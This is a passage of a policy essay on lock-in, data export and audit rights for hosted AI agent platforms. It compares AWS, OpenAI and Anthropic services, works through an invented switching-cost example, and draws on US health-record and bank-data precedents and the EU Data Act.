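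The underlying infrastructure has more specific defaults. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) gives a limit of 1 gigabyte per session and a retention period of 14 idle days. Managed Agents run on AgentCore by default, so the same limits may apply, though AWS does not confirm this on the product page. If they do, the agent's working files from run 5521 could disappear two weeks after the session's last activity, probably before the applicant complained. AWS lets AgentCore customers attach their own storage, so a company that anticipated complaints could keep the files longer.

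### What the contracts allow

Preview customers have weak rights. *Beta Service Content Deletion on Termination*, a record from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks contract changes, quotes the clause that AWS applies to previews. Previews are for evaluation, and customers should not use them for sensitive data. When access ends, AWS may delete the customer's content and might not move it to the finished version. A careful recruitment company would therefore keep real applicants' data out of the preview.

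AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, contains several other terms that would affect an investigation. Under it, AWS:

- gives 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, but only if the function is generally available, and with exceptions for emergencies and legal reasons
- lets a customer whose contract has ended retrieve content for 30 days, once the customer has paid all its bills
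- can end the contract immediately if its relationship with a partner that supplies the technology ends, in which case the 30-day promise does not apply
- can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website
- is not bound by extra terms in a customer's purchasing questionnaire
- can charge the customer for legal fees and staff time spent answering subpoenas connected with certain claims by third parties.

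The third of these could matter a great deal for a service built on OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI and AWS fell out, AWS could close the service at once and would not have to give the recruitment company time to collect its records. If a buyer asks about audit access before signing, the clause on questionnaires means that AWS need not honour its answer unless the answer becomes part of a negotiated contract. Large customers often negotiate such contracts, and mandatory law can override the standard terms, but small software companies usually accept what the provider offers.

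A provider can still revise the wording of its terms within weeks. ConductAtlas lists three changes to AWS's service terms between 30 July and 2 September 2026. A customer that dislikes the new version has to accept it or move its product, so a regulator has to worry more about how hard it is for customers to leave than about how old a clause is.

### Two better-documented services

OpenAI also runs the Codex harness itself, through a service it introduced in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). According to OpenAI's developer documentation, which is more precise than the page for the Bedrock service, customers can list their sessions and retrieve saved messages, tool calls and the outcome of each turn. Files that the agent places in an output folder remain downloadable after the workspace expires. Other files may be lost, because OpenAI can delete the workspace after an hour with neither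 activity nor automatic keep-alive signals, and customers cannot change that period. They can save a template of the settings, but it does not include the contents of a running workspace.

Anthropic's rival service, Claude Managed Agents, records a session as a series of events. Anthropic's *Listar eventos*, a reference page for developers, explains how to filter them by type and time. For built-in tools and tools connected through MCP, the events can show whether the permission check returned "allow", "ask" or "deny". The event for a custom tool, which the customer's own application runs, gives the tool's name, its inputs and the time but no permission result. Anthropic also records an event for each compaction. Events for the model's reasoning do not include the reasoning itself.

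| | Bedrock Managed Agents | OpenAI's Agents API | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Public preview | Public beta | Beta |
| What customers can inspect | A log of "every action", with no public list of fields on the product page | Messages, tool calls and turn outcomes | Events, including tool inputs and, for built-in and MCP tools, permission results |
| What they can take away | Not stated on the product page | Saved records and output files | Event records |
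| What they may be unable to recover | Preview content, after access ends | Other workspace files, after the workspace expires | The model's reasoning |

For application 287, Anthropic's event list looks the most useful of the three if the agent wrote the rejection through MCP, because the list could show that the permission check allowed it. If the agent used a custom tool, the recruitment company would have to record any such check itself. But both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces work through the customer's account, so an auditor would still depend on the recruitment company's cooperation.

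AWS has also offered a preview of Anthropic's service since 1 December 2026. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account, and that customers can trace its activity with AWS's existing logging products. If the file tool ran in the recruitment company's account, the company could add its own record of how many attachments the tool had received.

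### When is it worth moving?

Suppose the recruitment-software company finds a platform that would save it €60,000 a year for three years. Future savings are worth less than money today, so the company discounts them at 8% a year:

60,000 / 1.08 + 60,000 / 1.08² + 60,000 / 1.08³ ≈ €155,000

The company would have to spend €110,000 to reconnect the tools, rewrite the permissions and test the product on the new platform. If the old platform does not export the agent's state, rebuilding that state would cost another €60,000.

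| | State must be rebuilt | State can be exported |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the savings | €155,000 | €155,000 |
| Cost of moving | €170,000 | €110,000 |
| Gain or loss | −€15,000 | +€45,000 |

The company moves only if it can export the state, although the new platform is equally good in both cases. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. With a fourth year, the savings would be worth about €199,000 in total, and the company would move even if it couldn't export the state.

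A customer can also become stuck without noticing. By the same calculation, moving is worthwhile only if rebuilding the state costs less than about €45,000. If that cost grew by €20,000 with each year of use, the company could still leave profitably after two years but not after three. The old platform could charge up to about €43,000 a year more than its rival before the company gained by leaving if it allowed exports, or about €66,000 a year more if it didn't.

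An export saves the company the €60,000 only if the new platform can use the exported file. If the file were full of encrypted reasoning, the company would save almost none of that money.

Easier switching may also do little for the applicant. If the new platform cost the same as the old one but kept much better logs, the company would have to pay €110,000 for an improvement that mainly benefited people it had rejected. Competition can lower the price of a hosted agent without making the agent easier to investigate, so export rights cannot replace a duty to keep records.

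### Health records in the United States

American hospitals went through much of this process with electronic patient records. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors' practices money to adopt them, and the payments eventually exceeded $30 billion. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, but many of these systems exchanged data poorly. In 2015 the federal office for health information technology told Congress that some developers charged high fees to connect systems or export records, and that some contracts restricted information sharing.

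Congress banned "information blocking" in December 2016, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for software developers. Hospitals and developers had to comply from April 2021. The government began enforcing the penalties against developers in September 2023, more than 14 years after Congress approved the subsidies.

The eventual remedy was sensible. From the end of 2023, developers of certified systems had to let a hospital export one patient's full electronic record without the developer's help, and every patient's record when it wanted to change systems. Developers could choose the file format but had to publish a description of it. The same approach would suit agents, with one export for a single application and another for all of a customer's runs.

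This history is good evidence that customers can invest heavily before anyone secures their right to leave. It is weaker evidence that providers alone cause the problem, because the government paid hospitals to buy quickly without first requiring good data exchange. Switching may also be easier for a recruitment company than for a hospital, which has to keep a patient's history for many years. The company could let its current runs finish on the old platform and start new ones elsewhere.

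### Bank data and the fight over fees

The American dispute over bank data shows what can happen while a rule is unsettled. A 2010 law gave customers a right to obtain their account data electronically, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finish the detailed rule until October 2024. By then, budgeting and payment apps relied on *aggregators*, companies such as Plaid that collect account data from banks, usually without paying them. The rule would have prohibited banks from charging for access.

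A bank and two industry groups sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and in October a court barred the bureau from enforcing it while it did so. JPMorgan Chase had already told aggregators in July it intended to charge them. By November it had signed contracts with the companies that made more than 95% of the data requests to its systems, at lower prices than it had first proposed.

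Delay helped the company that controlled access. Any later ban on fees would have to override signed contracts, whereas the 2024 rule would largely have confirmed existing practice. But the dispute also counts against the simple view that established terms stay fixed, since they may last only as long as they suit whoever has the power to change them. Free access had been normal for years, and many businesses depended on it, yet one large bank ended it on its own systems within months.

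Applicants assessed by agents are probably in a worse position than bank customers were. The aggregators were large enough to bargain, but no company bargains for rejected applicants. When a bank offered no better route, apps sometimes collected data by logging in with a customer's password, but rejected applicants have no password that would open the log of run 5521.

### Collingridge's dilemma

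In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments often act at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, "control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, lead in petrol, refiners and carmakers had designed fuels and engines around the additive, so removing it meant changing both.

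Collingridge argued that because people will make mistakes about new technologies, they should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, watch for signs of error, and keep other options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The first half of the dilemma applies less strongly to record-keeping rules than to most other rules about agents. A regulator may not know which harms screening agents will cause, but can be confident that investigators will need the tool results and the name of whoever switched off the approval step. Requiring records also makes it easier to discover other harms before regulation becomes difficult. A law that fixed the agent's design or the exact format of its messages would not have these advantages.

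### The case for waiting

Early rules can lock in immature designs, as a rule that named MCP's session identifier would have done. That risk does not justify letting a provider delete the only copy of a tool result.

Rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over more customers. Privacy law provides some evidence of this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. An export duty might have a different effect, because it lets small suppliers win customers from large ones. But a start-up that had to build a perfect export before its first sale might never make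 that sale, so lighter duties for small platforms would be reasonable.

On a more optimistic view, competition and shared standards will solve the problem. Developers can already reuse parts of a harness outside the service that sells it. Cloudflare (2026), which runs internet infrastructure, published an experimental example that adapts Codex's code to its own platform. The example keeps conversations, files and completed tool results across restarts, and can still use an OpenAI model. *OpenAI te vende la infraestructura de Codex en caja cerrada* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that customers of OpenAI's Agents API can also run the workspace on their own systems or with several other suppliers. Protocols now under the Agentic AI Foundation should make it easier to reconnect tools after switching services.

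These are real alternatives, and they make it less likely that one company's terms will become permanent. But they require engineering skill, and a company that moves to Cloudflare's platform becomes dependent on Cloudflare.

Providers also compete to offer what buyers want, which may differ from what an applicant needs. For example, Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention policy for business customers of two of its strongest models, while OpenAI began testing a way to detect misuse without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many businesses will prefer OpenAI's approach because they have good reasons to keep their data confidential. If it prevails, providers will hold less evidence, and an investigator will depend more on the employer's own records.

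### Exports and audits as minimum rights

A minimum export right is the most useful early remedy because it stays valuable even if regulators later change their minds about everything else. It should cover messages, tool results, files, memories, permission rules, pending tasks and the settings in force. The provider could choose the format and publish a description of it, as developers of health record software had to.

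Customers also need the right to export while the service is running. A customer who first exports in the 30 days after termination would learn too late that the export lacks the tool results, and AWS's agreement withdraws even those 30 days in some circumstances. Regular exports would give the customer time to complain and would reduce the damage from a sudden closure.

Audit rights need protection from contract terms. If the right to inspect were only a default, a platform provider could remove it in its standard terms, and the recruitment company would probably accept them. The EU's Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data, already has suitable wording. Under the Act, terms that take away the data rights of users of connected products, such as cars and appliances, are not binding. A similar rule for agents could let the employer, its auditor and a regulator examine the relevant run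 regardless of the supply contract.

Such a right could still be too expensive to use if the provider charged for every hour its staff spent on a request. The provider should pay for the standard export, while an auditor who wants something unusual could pay a reasonable amount for it. Confidentiality terms would remain valid unless they prevented an auditor from reporting a fault to the authorities.

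Function-based rules, such as "an outsider can trace each rejection to the files the agent received", should also be reviewed every two years, so that regulators can remove duties that proved useless and add events they overlooked. The old duty should continue until a new one replaces it, because the bank-data dispute shows how much a powerful company can change while everyone waits for a revised rule.

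Liu also recommends public investment in open reference harnesses, which organisations with few engineers could inspect and adapt. Those leaving a commercial provider could then load what they export into a reference harness. It would need maintenance for years, however, and without a long-term budget it could soon fall behind commercial products.

### Does the EU Data Act cover hosted agents?

The Data Act comes closest to a ready-made remedy for lock-in, and it probably covers many hosted agents. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover services that give customers on-demand network access to shared computing resources, which customers can expand or release with little effort. These include cloud platforms and much online software. A service like Bedrock's, which supplies workspaces, storage and processing on demand, seems to fit. It is less certain that the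 rules would cover a service that only returned a model's answers. The Act does not mention agents, so a regulator or court would have to apply the general definition.

A customer of a covered service need give no more than two months' notice and can then normally complete the move within 30 days. Providers can extend that period to up to seven months if they show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Customers must then have at least another 30 days to retrieve their data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring data out.

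For the recruitment company, these rights could remove some of the €60,000 cost of rebuilding the agent's state. Three limits would reduce their value.

The switching rules do not apply to non-production versions that a provider offers for a limited time for testing and evaluation. AWS describes its previews in similar words. Customers may therefore have the weakest rights when they make their first design choices. A provider could not safely rely on this exemption forever, since a "preview" that customers had used for years to make real hiring decisions would be hard to describe as a short test.

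Second, the Act covers the customer's inputs and outputs and the metadata generated by the customer's use of the service, but excludes data protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. The applications, tool results and written decisions should qualify for export. A provider could argue that encrypted reasoning and compaction items are excluded because they reveal how its model works. Where no recognised standard exists, a platform must export data in a common machine-readable format, but it does not have to make a competitor's agent behave the same way.

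Third, the rights belong to the customer who switches. The recruitment company could use them against the platform provider, and the employer could probably use them against the recruitment company. Neither could use them to inspect the provider's harness, and the applicant could not use them at all.

The Commission has to evaluate the Data Act by 12 September 2028, nine months after the AI Act's hiring duties begin. It could issue guidance sooner to clarify that agent histories and tool results are exportable data. Closing the gap for previews would take an amendment, which could test whether the agent makes decisions about real people. AWS could then still offer previews on experimental terms, but the recruitment company would have a right to its records from the first real job application.
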